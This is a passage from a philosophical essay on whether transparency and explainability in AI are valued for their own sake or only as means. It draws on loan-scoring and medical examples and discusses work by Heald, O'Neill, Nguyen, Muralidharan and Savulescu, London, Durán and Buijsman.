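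Another difficulty is that information may be part of the end it serves. Turilli and Floridi cite a writer on corporate governance who holds that without transparency, accountability "would not exist in any meaningful way". If holding a bank to account partly consists in the bank's giving an account of what it did, then the information is more like an ingredient of accountability than a tool for producing it. Transparency could then be irreplaceable even if it had no worth apart from accountability.

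### Purposes in government and in AI

Advocates of open government have long defended it on both intrinsic and instrumental grounds. Hudson (2016) finds weaknesses in both the intrinsic argument, that people have a right to open government whatever its results, and the instrumental one, that it reduces corruption and poverty and increases prosperity. Heald (2022), in *The Uses and Abuses of Transparency*, takes the instrumental view and infers that governments have to trade transparency off against anonymity, confidentiality, privacy and security.

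People trade off even things they value for their own sake, such as friendship and knowledge, so the need for trade-offs does not show that transparency is merely a means. But if transparency is only a means, the right amount is whatever best serves the purpose, and any more is wasteful or harmful. Heald graphs government effectiveness against transparency. An optimist expects effectiveness to rise for a long way as transparency increases, then dip a little. A pessimist thinks that a secretive government works fairly well, that some openness improves it, and that complete openness makes it work worse than complete secrecy would. The curves illustrate assumptions, and Heald does not claim to have measured them.

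Heald also distinguishes transparency about events, such as results and spending, from transparency about processes. British universities publish their rules for marking examinations, so students can check that the procedure is fair, but not the marks that each examiner first gave to each script. Heald suggests that if universities published those marks too, examiners might set questions that they could mark more mechanically. That could make the examinations worse, and so damage what the marking procedure is there to protect.

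For AI, Alpsancar, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Explanation needs and ethical demands*, similarly deny that explainability is a value in itself, because explanations are not always useful, appropriate or wanted. *Explanation needs and ethical demands* sorts the purposes that people ascribe to explainable AI into four kinds:

- **Functional**: developers want to debug or improve a system. The bank's engineers might want to know why the scorecard treats monthly income as yearly income.
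- **Epistemic**: researchers want to learn something about the world with the help of AI, such as which events in a borrower's life lead to default.
- **Economic**: companies want satisfied users. The bank would like refused applicants to keep their savings accounts.
- **Ethical, political or legal**: regulators and affected people want the system to comply with laws and codes, for instance by letting an applicant contest a refusal.

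An explanation can serve one of these purposes and fail another. A bank's friendly paragraph about "your overall financial profile" may keep a customer but give them nothing to contest. If a survey then finds that customers liked the explanation, the bank has evidence only that it served the economic purpose.

The philosopher Scott Robbins has argued that a general demand for explainable AI is misdirected. *Unpacking the Purposes of Explainable AI* (Alpsancar, Matzner and Philippi, 2024) sets out three of his objections. The first is that the decision needs explaining, not the process that led to it. The second is that many systems carry so little risk that explanations are pointless. The third is that people build high-risk systems precisely for problems where they don't know which factors matter, so it is contradictory to demand that such a system use factors they already understand. The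 paper accepts that not every system has to be explainable, but rejects Robbins's idea of sorting decisions into those that need explanations and those that don't. Whether a loan refusal needs one depends on who receives it and what they can do next. Robbins's third objection also seems too strong. The pneumonia researchers did not know in advance which factors mattered, but they still had good reason to ask which ones their model had picked up.

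### When disclosure works against its purpose

If transparency is a means, it can fail or even produce the opposite of what people wanted from it. Trust is the best-known example. O'Neill (2002), in *Without Trust We Cannot Stand*, excerpts from that year's BBC Reith Lectures, argues that guarantees cannot replace trust, because the people who check must themselves be trusted at some point. She describes British schools and hospitals working to published indicators that officials chose because they were easy to measure. A school that the public judges by examination results has a reason to pick the easier examination, even if the syllabus is worse. The public then complains that professionals chase targets, although the system requires them to.

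O'Neill's evidence is that reports of mistrust grew as this kind of accountability spread. This is weak support, because the two trends could have other causes and because she herself doubts, in the same lectures, that the polls show a real fall in trust. She notes that people who say they distrust hospitals still want their operations.

O'Neill also makes an argument about deception that does not depend on the polls. In *Trust and Transparency*, her fourth lecture, she grants that transparency destroys secrecy but says it may not limit deception and deliberate misinformation. People who know the public will read everything they write may "massage the truth", leaving readers with more documents but less honesty. For example, a referee may write a bland, uninformative reference for a weak candidate.

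In *Transparency is Surveillance*, Nguyen argues that the damage can go beyond false reporting and change what experts do. Public oversight requires experts to justify themselves to people outside their field, who can't assess many of their real reasons. Some of these reasons are technical, and others rest on trained perception, as when a paediatrician sees at a glance that a baby is ill. Experts therefore feel pressure to find reasons that outsiders can follow.

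Experts may respond by inventing a public reason and acting as before, which is the deception that worried O'Neill. If overseers can check the stated reasons, experts may take only actions they can defend in public. At worst, they adopt the public measure as their own goal. In one of Nguyen's examples, members of Congress accused the US National Endowment for the Arts of misusing money because the plays it funded sold too few tickets. An arts funder in that position could rule out plays that were sure to lose money and choose the best of the rest, or it could start choosing plays because they would sell. In another example, the US State Department rated countries' efforts against sex trafficking by counting arrests and convictions. By that measure, a country that reduced trafficking by reducing poverty appeared to be failing because it had fewer traffickers to convict.

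These cases concern people. A trained model does not change its parameters because somebody is watching, but the people who design it might change their choices. A bank that had to defend every input to the public could drop a useful one because it is hard to explain, or build a simple scorecard for display while its staff rely on something else.

The best reply to Nguyen starts from his own concessions. He chose cases of the most intrusive kind of transparency, in which non-experts judge experts by crude measures, and he thinks transparency is often necessary because outsiders can't tell a corrupt expert from one who sees something they can't. Having other experts examine decisions may avoid much of the harm, because nobody has to simplify the decisions for them. Nguyen answers that the public then has to trust those experts, who may be hoping for jobs in the industry they regulate. He offers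 a partial solution from the philosopher Philip Kitcher. People can see that bridges stay up, so they can trust engineers, then the materials scientists whom the engineers trust, and so on into fields they can't judge directly.

Nguyen also accepts that transparency is particularly justified for the COMPAS reoffending program. Its errors have serious consequences, and its developers had to choose between conceptions of fairness, on which machine learning experts have no special authority. The bank's statisticians likewise know how well years in a job predict repayment, but not whether it is fair to mark down people who have just changed jobs. Nguyen's argument is therefore a stronger objection to publishing a single score for every hospital than to opening a lending model to outside criticism.

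A disclosure can also meet every formal requirement without informing its readers. Heald calls the gap between apparent and effective transparency a "transparency illusion". The United Kingdom scores highly in international rankings of fiscal transparency, but for decades its Treasury favoured public-private partnerships that kept liabilities off the government's balance sheet. The Treasury officially denied that this was the motive, but in 2018 the chief executive of the civil service told a parliamentary committee that it was. As organisations learn how the rankings are calculated, they can improve their scores even as the public understands less.

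The legal scholar David Pozen, quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, concludes that transparency is "not, in itself, a coherent normative ideal" and will do good in some circumstances and harm in others. The examples support his claim that the effects vary, but they don't settle whether transparency is an ideal in itself, because something can be worth having for its own sake and still have bad effects. Someone who hurts a friend with a true answer can regret the hurt and still think they owed the friend the truth.

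### Reasons why a decision is right

Muralidharan and Savulescu (2026) argue that justifiability makes transparency unnecessary. Justifiability concerns why a decision is correct, not how a system reached it. They define transparency as the openness of an algorithm's inner workings to scrutiny, which is narrower than the transparency called for in most AI codes. What makes a decision correct depends on the context. It may be the patient's interests and priorities for a medical treatment, or weights and schedules for stacking containers in a shipyard.

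They imagine a system called Justifiable AI, in which a black box makes a recommendation and a second model, trained on the relevant subject matter and on moral philosophy, produces an argument that the recommendation is correct. A person reads the argument and decides whether to accept it. The argument need not match how the black box arrived at its answer. The second model supplies *normative* reasons, which count in favour of a decision, and not *motivating* reasons, which explain how someone came to make it. People's normative and motivating reasons often differ. For example, a manager may hire the best candidate because they went to the same school.

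In their main example, Chemo, a patient called Dave has late-stage cancer and a few months to live. Chemotherapy and radiotherapy might give him a few more years, with some possibility of remission, but would probably cause nausea, loss of appetite and mouth ulcers. Dave comes from a culture centred on food and sees little point in living if he can't enjoy it with his community. Palliative care therefore suits him better, though he doesn't see this clearly. His doctor, Susan, leans towards chemotherapy, but a decision-support program recommends palliative care, partly because of Dave's ethnicity, which correlates with his preferences and his susceptibility to side effects.

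A transparent program would reveal that ethnicity influenced the recommendation. Dave might then reject the recommendation as racist and choose the treatment that is worse for him. A justifiable program would give the reason that chemotherapy would take away the meals he lives for. Susan had typed Dave's background into the notes but overlooked it when she weighed the side effects, so she would see her mistake from this argument. Knowing only that the program is usually right wouldn't help her find the mistake, because she can't tell whether her reasoning was sound, in which case the program is probably wrong this time, or whether she missed something, in which case it is probably right.

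The case shows that knowing how a program reached an answer is different from knowing whether the answer is good, but it does so partly because we are told in advance that the recommendation is correct. Suppose Dave shares the ethnicity but has never cared much about food. If the second model's stated reason is the meals, he can say that it is wrong about him, and justifiability works well. But if the stated reason is the general burden of treatment for patients with his diagnosis, he may find that persuasive and never learn that the program grouped him with people whose priorities he doesn't share. An explanation that mentioned ethnicity would at least have prompted him to ask about this.

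### Fairness, planning, challenge and trust

Muralidharan and Savulescu apply the same reasoning to four proposed purposes of transparency. Fairness is the hardest for them, and they illustrate the difficulty themselves with a case called Bank Loan. Sam, a Black applicant with a credit score of 680, asks a bank for a loan. The black box is racist and recommends refusal. The second model's explanation is that Sam's score is below 720 and his income falls within a certain bracket. The system usually refuses similar White applicants only when their scores fall to about 660. Either threshold would be reasonable if the bank applied it to everyone, so a banker who looks at one file at a time sees nothing wrong.

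| Credit score | Black applicant | Similar White applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Below 660 | Refused | Refused |
| 660 to 719 | Refused | Approved |
| 720 or above | Approved | Approved |

They agree that this is unjust but deny that opening up the algorithm is the remedy. An auditor can instead compare the bank's justifications for its decisions. If the bank rejects one applicant because a credit score of 680 is too low but approves another with the same score and a similar income, it can't defend both decisions. They also argue that reading the algorithm would not settle the matter, because even a fair algorithm may use race. If past injustice has left Black applicants with less wealth and riskier finances in ways the other data don't capture, race helps predict repayment. An algorithm that predicts repayment accurately for every group will then use race or a stand-in such as an address. They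 call such an algorithm procedurally fair, though perhaps unfair in its results.

Many people would dispute that use of "fair". American law also forbids lenders to discriminate by race. A regulator enforcing that law needs to see a model's inner workings, because finding race among the inputs is important evidence even before the regulator compares any decisions.

Comparing justifications is also less dependable than their example suggests. Sam's case is easy to catch because the second model gives a number each time. Suppose the model instead refuses one Black applicant for a short job history, another for a recent missed payment and a third for low savings, but ignores the same weaknesses in White applicants' files. Its justifications don't contradict each other. An auditor would find the bias by comparing decisions on applicants with similar finances, which is possible even with a black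 box that gives no justifications.

A variant called Fair Bank Loan tests whether the algorithm's own criteria matter. A banker refuses a loan to Shyam, an Indian man with a score of 680, because the bank requires 700 from everyone. The bank then adds an algorithm that gives the same threshold but secretly uses 710 for Indian applicants, none of whom happens to score between 700 and 710. Muralidharan and Savulescu say that the procedure is still fair, because the banker makes the same decisions for the same reasons as they did without the algorithm. If an Indian applicant had a score of 705, an alert banker would see that the stated reason for refusal didn't match the score and would approve the loan. They argue that people don't read the minds of human decision-makers either, and ask only for reasonable rationales, applied consistently.

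That answer makes the applicant's protection depend on the banker. A banker with sixty files to clear may accept the refusal at 705. Muralidharan and Savulescu could reply that such a banker is not using the system properly, but a bank that knows about the hidden threshold of 710 can remove it instead of relying on the banker to notice.

The second purpose is planning. People want to know how a system decides so that they can get a better result next time. Muralidharan and Savulescu answer that this knowledge may be useless: if the algorithm marks Sam down for being Black, he can't change that. He would do better with a banker who responds to good reasons, because he can try to keep a decent credit score and earn a sufficient income. They grant that a justification may mislead people about how to change the algorithm's output, but think this doesn't matter as long as a person makes the final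 decision.

It matters if the banker usually follows the score. The applicant with an income of 40, a debt of 10 and three years in the job scored 80 and needed 100. Citing high debt would be a reasonable justification for the refusal. But the applicant might then pay off half the debt, apply again and be refused a second time with a score of 80 − 15 + 30 = 95. Anyone with the formula could work out that the debt has to fall to about 3.3.

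On challenges, they argue that a decision is open to proper criticism only if it fails the relevant standards, regardless of its origin. They pose a dilemma for anyone who thinks Dave should know about the role of his ethnicity. If knowing would not change his priorities, the information is irrelevant to whether palliative care suits him. If it would, he would be changing them arbitrarily, as if because of a coin toss.

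The dilemma holds only when the decision is right. A person who challenges a decision usually doesn't know yet whether it is right and needs the considerations against it, but the second model is designed to produce arguments in favour. If the bank had recorded a debt of 10 when the true figure was 3, a justification that quoted the debt would expose the error, while one that focused on the applicant's modest income would hide it, even if every statement in it was true.

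Muralidharan and Savulescu say that present AI systems are not moral agents, so on many accounts of trust they can't be trustworthy. On other accounts, a system is trustworthy if it reliably does its job, and transparency does not make it more reliable. Justifiability can make decisions more reliable, they argue, because a false conclusion is hard to defend without a mistake of fact or logic, which an expert may spot. Justifiability also lets the expert take responsibility. People trust a mechanic who will refund the money if a repair fails over an equally good one who won't, and a doctor who understands why a treatment is right can similarly take responsibility for it.

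The claim that transparency does not improve reliability is too sweeping. In the pneumonia project, researchers who read one model's rules learned that it rated asthmatics as low-risk, and decided not to use the neural networks on patients. A justifying model's explanation for sending an asthmatic home might have exposed the same error, but only to a doctor reading that patient's file. The readable rule exposed the error for all asthmatics before anyone used the system.

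### Persuasive justifications that are false

The second model produces an argument for the black box's decision whether or not the decision is right, and a fluent argument may persuade people to accept a bad decision. Muralidharan and Savulescu make three replies. Whether a justification is good is a separate question from whether people can recognise a bad one. Developers can make the black box as reliable as possible, so that fewer bad decisions need defending. And people are better at finding errors in someone else's argument than at constructing a sound one from scratch, which is why scientists use peer review.

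The first reply is true but doesn't help their case. They claim that justifiability serves people's goals at least as well as transparency, and a justification that readers can't tell from a false one doesn't serve those goals. The third reply compares checking an argument with writing one, but Susan doesn't have to choose between them. It should compare the decisions she makes with the argument in front of her to those she makes without it.

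Their own example shows how much this matters. They compare program A, which is right 99 per cent of the time and gives no reasons, with program B, which is right 80 per cent of the time and gives reasons. They say that when the two disagree, B's reasons may show that A has made one of its rare mistakes. Suppose that every case has two options and that the programs err independently. In 1,000 cases, A will be right and B wrong about 198 times, and B right and A wrong about 8 times. A reader who switches to B when its reasons seem good can gain at most 8 correct decisions. If the reader accepts false reasons in only 5 per cent of the other 198 cases, about 10 correct decisions become wrong ones, and the reader would have done better to ignore the reasons.

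A developer could avoid this by attaching the second model to A. About 10 decisions in 1,000 would still be wrong, each with an argument in its favour. The benefit would depend on how many of these readers caught and how many good decisions they overturned by mistake. Muralidharan and Savulescu report evidence that language models invent more when someone asks them to defend a falsehood. This helps a reader who knows the subject well enough to notice the inventions, but it helps Dave less.

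For fairness, they call for regular audits and transparency about the training data and validation methods, in addition to justifications. They observe that these audits and disclosures don't require anyone to look inside the algorithm, so the proposal is consistent with their narrow definition of transparency. But codes of AI ethics commonly count disclosing data and testing as transparency, so in the usual sense of the word, their proposal keeps some of the transparency they say AI guidelines should replace. Their argument gives a good reason not to treat access to inner workings as the answer to every problem, but it does not show that a bank could stop telling outsiders about its system.

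It also does not show that every reason for transparency is a reason for something else, because there could be purposes beyond these four. Colaner, Vredenburgh and Lazar, for instance, each defend explanations for reasons that are not just about better decisions.

### Choosing the means once the purpose is clear

Transparency may be indispensable even if it is only a means. Insulin has only instrumental value, yet people with type 1 diabetes need it to survive. The argument does rule out demanding transparency without stating a purpose, since nobody could then tell which information would satisfy the demand or whether something other than transparency would do.

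Buchholz (2022), in *A Means-End Account of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, turns this into a procedure for choosing explanations. One has to specify the *topic* (what needs explaining), the *stakeholder* (who receives the explanation) and the *goal* (why they want it), and only then the *instrument* (the method that produces it). For a given topic and stakeholder, one should adopt an instrument if and only if it furthers the goal. An applicant with no technical training who wants to know why the bank refused a loan has little use for a detailed account of a network's internal processes. But the same applicant might also be curious about machine learning and want that account, so one has to know the goal as well as the stakeholder.

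Goals can form a chain, in which an explanation helps the applicant understand the decision, understanding it lets them find an error, and finding the error lets them win an appeal. Buchholz recommends working backwards from the final goal. The bank would first ask what wins appeals, then what the applicant has to understand, and only then choose a method of explanation. He criticises the EU's data protection regulation and the draft of its AI Act for requiring transparency without specifying precisely what people should come to know.

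His rule needs a limit. Sending an applicant the files of everyone the bank approved last year might well help the applicant understand the refusal, but it would violate those customers' privacy. Buchholz treats such obstacles as sometimes preventing us from using an instrument that we ought in principle to use. It seems more accurate to say that the bank ought not to send the files, because it has other duties besides explaining the refusal.

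For the scorecard, naming the purpose shows where a substitute exists:

| Purpose | What transparency would supply | Another way to serve it |
|---|---|---|
| Correct a wrong debt figure | The recorded figures, sent to the applicant | Staff check every refusal against the original documents |
| Detect different treatment by race | The formula, open to a regulator | The regulator compares decisions on applicants with similar finances |
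| Keep the loan officer from relying on bad scores | Error rates for each kind of applicant | The bank sends all self-employed applicants to a specialist |
| Help an applicant qualify next time | The parameters and the threshold | An adviser at the bank prepares the next application |

A substitute for transparency that serves one purpose may not serve the others. Checking documents would correct the debt figure but not a racial disparity. Publishing the formula could serve several purposes at once, so a bank that wants to keep it secret may need several substitutes and should count the cost of all of them.

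Some purposes are also hard to name in advance. Nobody set out to discover what the pneumonia model had learned about asthma, for example. Looking for unknown faults is a legitimate purpose, and it favours broad access for people who know the subject, because a test designed for a known fault is likely to miss an unknown one. Transparency is still a means here, but researchers would lose this benefit if a rule made them specify exactly what they expected to find.

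The substitutes in the table also depend on information. An applicant who doubts that staff check every refusal needs evidence that they do, such as a record an outsider can inspect. A bank that offers a good test record in place of an explanation has to disclose what it tested, on whom, and how often the system was wrong.

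## Deciding whether a well-tested system may stay unexplained

If transparency matters only because it leads to good decisions, a bank might argue that good decisions are enough. Suppose tests on thousands of past loans confirm that its neural network predicts repayment more accurately than its loan officers do. The bank could then publish the test results and leave the network unexplained. Several philosophers defend this position, mostly with examples from medicine, where a less accurate system can lead to deaths.

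### Treatments that worked before anyone knew why

Alex John London, a philosopher who works on medical ethics, argued in 2019 that doctors often rely on treatments they can't explain. For nearly a century, they prescribed aspirin for pain without knowing how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilise patients' moods for half a century, and its mechanism is still uncertain. Evidence that patients got better justified these treatments.

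Plausible explanations have also misled doctors. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to smaller operations for breast cancer because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would keep the cancer from returning. Clinical trials eventually showed they were wrong. In another trial, people at high risk of lung cancer took large doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A, which many had expected to protect them. They developed cancer and died more often than the comparison group, and the researchers stopped the trial early.

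London concludes that when we know little about underlying causes, testing whether a system works matters more than explaining it. A hospital that chooses a less accurate model because people can understand it will miss more illnesses or order more needless tests. He calls a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice". But he wants hospitals to have more than a developer's word that a model is accurate. He says regulators should restrict each system to the specific tasks on which it has proved accurate. Developers should test it on data from varied settings and compare it with ordinary care in trials that measure patients' health, and hospitals should keep checking it afterwards.

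London thinks the pneumonia model that rated asthmatics as low-risk supports his view, although it looks like a counterexample. The model had learned to predict the chance of dying under standard care, and it was right about that. The mistake would have been to use it to answer a different question, which is who can safely stay at home. He adds that being able to read a model can lead people to mistake its associations for causes. This is a fair warning, but somebody still has to notice that the two questions differ, and in the actual project the researchers noticed because they could read a rule.

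The comparison with drugs has limits too. In *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) point out that hospitals let only specialists operate X-ray machines, because the operator has to understand the machine well enough to control its failures. A program that advises on treatment may be more like an X-ray machine than a drug. They also argue that a hospital can ask for both testing and explanation. An explanation can show a developer that a model relies on something medically implausible, so the developer can drop it before starting a slow and expensive trial with patients.

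### What makes an algorithm reliable

Durán and Jongsma (2021) generalize the argument in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* as computational reliabilism. On this view, a person is justified in believing a system's output if it came from a reliable process, meaning one that gives trustworthy results most of the time. In their example, doctors are justified in believing that a chemotherapy dose calculated by a program is right because the program is reliable, even if nobody can trace the calculation.

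They also argue that explaining the program would help less than people expect. Suppose the hospital runs a second program that displays the reasons for each dose. The doctors have reason to believe the display only if the second program represents the first one correctly, and they can't tell whether it does if the second program is opaque too. This is a good objection to untested post-hoc explanations. It doesn't apply to a formula like the scorecard, which people can read without a second program.

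Durán and Jongsma take four indicators of reliability from earlier work by Durán and Nico Formanek on computer simulations:

- **Verification and validation**: developers compare the program's results with known solutions and with experimental data.
- **Robustness analysis**: researchers find out whether a result reflects the core of the model or only a questionable simplification in it.
- **A history of successes and failures**: the methods used to build the program have worked, or failed, in earlier projects.
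- **Expert knowledge**: specialists judge the program and its results.

A high score on a test is therefore not enough. *Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) shows why with a neural network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained in 2016 on more than 1,850 identity photographs. About 1,120 showed people with no criminal convictions, and the rest showed people who had been convicted or were wanted by the police. Given a random face from each group, the network ranked the "criminal" one higher about 95 times in 100. When Wu and Zhang assigned the labels at random and retrained the network, its accuracy fell to 48 per cent, which suggests that it had first learned a real difference between the two sets of photographs.

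Durán still denies that the output would justify believing that a person is a criminal. Criminality depends on laws and social conditions, and the network had no connection to any accepted body of knowledge about them. He therefore groups the indicators into three types: technical performance, the use of sound scientific concepts and expertise, and acceptance by a community that debates and replicates the results. Wu and Zhang's network did well on the first type but failed the second. Experts had to know what went into the network and what its developers had trained it to predict to discover this failure.

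A system can also be reliable in one place and not in another. Durán reports that IBM's Watson for Oncology, a program that recommended cancer treatments, had succeeded in the United States, but that in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its recommendations matched those of local doctors. The mismatch doesn't prove that the program was wrong, since treatment customs differ between countries, but it does mean that a Danish hospital can't rely on the program's record in the United States.

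Computational reliabilism thus replaces one kind of transparency with another, since an outsider needs the test results, the history of the methods and the experts' objections instead of the network's parameters. Durán and Jongsma are not entirely consistent about whether the inner workings must be transparent. They say their approach doesn't require transparency, yet they list it among the indicators and at one point call it necessary, though not sufficient, for establishing that a black box is reliable.

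They say that a reliable output doesn't settle what to do. If a program correctly reports that a premature baby has a raised risk of a dangerous infection, one doctor might give antibiotics at once to be safe. Another might wait for symptoms, also to be safe, because antibiotics have side effects and the baby may never fall ill. Both accept the prediction, and explaining how the program reached it would not settle which doctor is right.

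### Krishnan's three problems

In 2020 the philosopher Maya Krishnan examined and rejected three reasons for demanding interpretability. Buijsman (2026) sets out Krishnan's answers in *Accuracy is not all you need!*, then argues against the position she shares with London and with Durán and Jongsma.

The justification problem is that decision-makers seem to need an explanation before they can justifiably believe an output. Krishnan's answer, which resembles computational reliabilism, is that a sufficiently reliable method provides the justification.

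The non-discrimination problem is that explanations may be necessary to find and prevent bias. Krishnan answers that auditors can find bias by comparing outcomes across groups, and that developers can reduce it without anyone understanding the model. Krishnan is largely right about detecting a disparity, but finding its source can require more information. In the case of the health-spending program, Obermeyer's team also needed to know what the program predicted. Krishnan could welcome the use of this information, since it concerns the program's purpose rather than its inner workings, but outsiders can use it only if somebody discloses it.

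The third problem, reconciliation, arises when a person and a system disagree and the person has to combine the two judgements. Krishnan suggests that knowing which features the system considered is enough. Buijsman finds this unlikely, because people's decisions improved little or not at all in experiments that showed them how much each feature mattered. The case for unexplained systems is weakest here, since people in high-stakes settings rarely let a system act alone.

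### Whether machines face a higher standard than people

Defenders of opaque systems often add that people are opaque too. A loan officer may sincerely say that an applicant's debt was too high when the applicant's accent made the difference. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) review evidence of such problems and worry that we hold automated decisions to an unrealistically high standard, perhaps because we overestimate how transparent people are. They propose that algorithms should justify decisions at the same level as people do. The philosopher Daniel Dennett calls this level the intentional stance, in which we explain behaviour by beliefs and aims rather than mechanism. A bank using this kind of explanation would tell an applicant that it wants to avoid defaults and took their debt as a warning sign, rather than give them a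 printout of the network's weights.

In three experiments, Andrea Bonezzi of New York University and colleagues found that people demanded more transparency from algorithms than from human decision-makers. The team's explanation is that we wrongly believe we understand how other people decide, according to Young's (2022) summary for the British Psychological Society.

Holding AI to a higher standard of transparency may still be justified. In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill attributes a two-premise argument to Zerilli and colleagues: opaque AI is at least as transparent as human decision-makers, and if so, it is a mistake to worry that opaque AI should be more transparent. The second premise is doubtful even if we grant the first, because one of two equally opaque decision-makers may be easier to improve. A bank can choose a readable model, but it can't redesign its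 loan officers' brains. A fault in the bank's model also affects every applicant, whereas one officer's prejudice affects the applicants at one branch.

The philosophers Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh defend a double standard. They mention in passing that people, unlike machines, have a right to privacy that protects them from intrusive inspection. Their main argument is that some situations call for more transparency from an algorithm than from a person, such as when a device malfunctions because of a technical detail. Suppose a bank's program refuses an applicant because it reads monthly income as yearly income. Saying that the program took the applicant's income to be too low would be a correct explanation at the level Zerilli and colleagues recommend, but to repair the program, an engineer would need to know how it handles the number. Somebody therefore needs the more detailed explanation,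 but it doesn't follow that every applicant does.

### An accurate system and accurate decisions

Buijsman accepts, for the sake of argument, that only results matter, but denies that we can predict them from a system's accuracy. In high-stakes settings a person usually makes the final decision, and may ignore the system's good advice or accept its bad advice.

Suppose the bank's model is right 90 per cent of the time and a loan officer 70 per cent. If the officer follows the model in 30 per cent of cases, chosen regardless of which is right, the share of correct decisions is 0.3 × 90 + 0.7 × 70 = 76 per cent. This is six points better than the officer alone, whereas following the model in every case would be 20 points better.

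We can see what the officer would need in order to do better by assuming that every case has two options and that the officer and the model err independently. In 100 cases:

| | Officer right | Officer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Model right** | 63 | 27 |
| **Model wrong** | 7 | 3 |

An officer who always follows the model makes 90 correct decisions. An officer who could tell whether the model or their own judgment was right whenever the two disagreed would make 97. They disagree in 34 cases, and the model is right in 27 of these, so an officer who knows nothing else should defer every time, but then the bank is paying for a human check that never changes a decision.

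Doctors can face the same choice with more at stake. Lim, Schaefer and Savulescu (2025), in *Critical Engagement*, imagine a doctor who favours one treatment while a highly accurate black box recommends another. She can keep to her own view, knowing it is probably the worse option, or defer to the system without learning what was wrong with her judgement. An explanation might show her that she had overlooked a genetic risk, or that the system had made one of its rare mistakes. A further medical test, or a list of the kinds of patient for whom the system does badly, could also help her separate the seven cases from the 27. Lim and colleagues conclude only that hospitals have a reason to prefer transparent systems, and that greater accuracy may outweigh this reason.

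In the experiments Buijsman collects, people were poor at combining their own judgement with a system's. In a 2023 study by Schemmer and colleagues, participants were paid extra for correctly judging whether hotel reviews were deceptive. After giving a first answer, they saw the answer of a system that was 86 per cent accurate and could then change their own. Buijsman reports that they were right 55.5 per cent of the time without the system and 53.9 per cent with it. When their first answer differed from the system's, they kept it 72 per cent of the time.

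Buijsman attributes the result to this stubbornness, but stubbornness can't fully explain it. If participants had switched in a random 28 per cent of disagreements, and their errors had been independent of the system's, their accuracy would have risen to about 64 per cent. Either they tended to switch when the system was wrong, or the reviews they saw included an unusual number of its mistakes. The fall is small, so the safest conclusion is that these participants gained nothing from a system far better at the task than they were.

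Telling people how accurate a system is has a limited effect on how often they agree with it. Buijsman reports that in a study of laypeople on an online work platform (Yin and colleagues, 2019), those told to expect 95 per cent accuracy agreed with the model 81 per cent of the time, and those told to expect 60 per cent still agreed 75 per cent of the time. Experience with the model mattered somewhat more. After participants got feedback halfway through, agreement settled at around 75 per cent if the model had been right 55 per cent of the time, and at 85 to 90 per cent if it had always been right. These figures overstate how often participants followed the model, since people often agree with a model because they reached the same answer themselves.

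People can also rely on a system too much. In a 2022 study by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, 181 professional recruiters assessed 44 job candidates with the help of AI. Recruiters with an 85 per cent accurate system did worse than those with a 75 per cent accurate one. They spent less time on the task and clicked less, which suggests that they had stopped checking. More experienced recruiters did better than others with the weaker system and worse with the stronger one, apparently because they were more inclined to think for themselves. Both groups had AI, so the comparison doesn't show that recruiters would have done better without it.

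A 2023 experiment tested GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, with 758 consultants at the Boston Consulting Group. Those who had the model did 40 per cent better than the others at developing product ideas but 23 per cent worse on a business problem for which it missed important context. A short training session made their performance on the business problem even worse. Buijsman thinks the consultants probably copied the model's answers. He may be right, but GPT-4 commonly gives reasons with its answers, so the experiment is weak evidence about the effect of withholding reasons.

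These studies date from 2019 to 2023, and today's models are much more capable than any system in them. A better model makes fewer mistakes for people to copy, but it also gives them fewer chances to notice one, and Dell'Acqua's recruiters paid less attention as their system improved. The percentages are not a reliable guide to current systems, but they still give a bank good reason to test its officers and its model together. Grote's *The Allure of Simplicity* similarly argues that opacity in medicine is a problem insofar as it may keep a model from working on new patients or keep clinicians and machines from deciding well together. Testing the model alone addresses the first problem but not the second.

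Buijsman's second argument is that explanations help people correct and dispute mistakes. Tesla's driving software once took the full moon for an orange traffic light and slowed cars down on the motorway. The cause was easy to guess from the moon's shape and colour, but many errors are harder to diagnose, and developers who don't know why a system fails can do little except retrain it with different data. An applicant who accepts the bank's facts but disputes its reasoning also needs to know that reasoning. An explainable system that starts out slightly less accurate than a black box could therefore overtake it after a few years of corrections. This is plausible, but Buijsman cites no study that compares two such systems over time, and he admits that the hope of targeted repairs may be partly wishful.

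He also grants that someone who cares only about outcomes has no reason to reject an opaque system if it leads to better final decisions despite all these difficulties. The bank could answer him with a trial in which some officers see the model's score and others don't. The trial wouldn't settle whether people have a claim to an explanation even when the results are better without one.

### What a readable model costs

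London's argument applies only where a hospital has to give up accuracy to get a model that people can understand. Rudin (2019), in *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions*, calls it a myth that there is necessarily a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. Rudin wants developers to build interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining black boxes afterwards.

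The evidence mostly supports this modest claim. Buijsman reports that studies have found no clear inverse relation between accuracy and explainability, citing four from 2020 to 2022, including one by Bell and colleagues on public policy and another on detecting fraud. Cinà and colleagues describe a model for predicting strokes that matched the most accurate machine learning methods and was as easy to read as the scoring systems doctors already used. In the pneumonia project, neural networks beat logistic regression, but Caruana's team later built a more accurate model that people could still read. The original gap was therefore due to the limits of logistic regression rather than to readability itself.

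Even without a general pattern, a readable model may be less accurate than an opaque one in a particular case. A bank can check by training both kinds of model on the same loans and comparing their accuracy on loans not used in training. The kind of data also matters. Cinà and colleagues note that a doctor can interpret a single entry in a health record, such as a glucose level, but not a single pixel in a scan. The examples above mostly involve data whose individual entries are meaningful, so they are good evidence about credit scoring but give little reason to expect a readable replacement for a chatbot.

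Even a real loss of accuracy may be worth accepting. Suppose the bank's readable model is right 85 per cent of the time, five points less than the black box, but the officer follows it in 60 per cent of cases instead of 30. If the officer is right 70 per cent of the time when not following a model, then 0.6 × 85 + 0.4 × 70 = 79 per cent of decisions are correct, compared with 76 per cent before. If the officer followed both models equally often, the black box would lead to more correct decisions. The better choice therefore depends on how officers respond to a readable model, which the bank has to measure.

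### Outputs that someone can check

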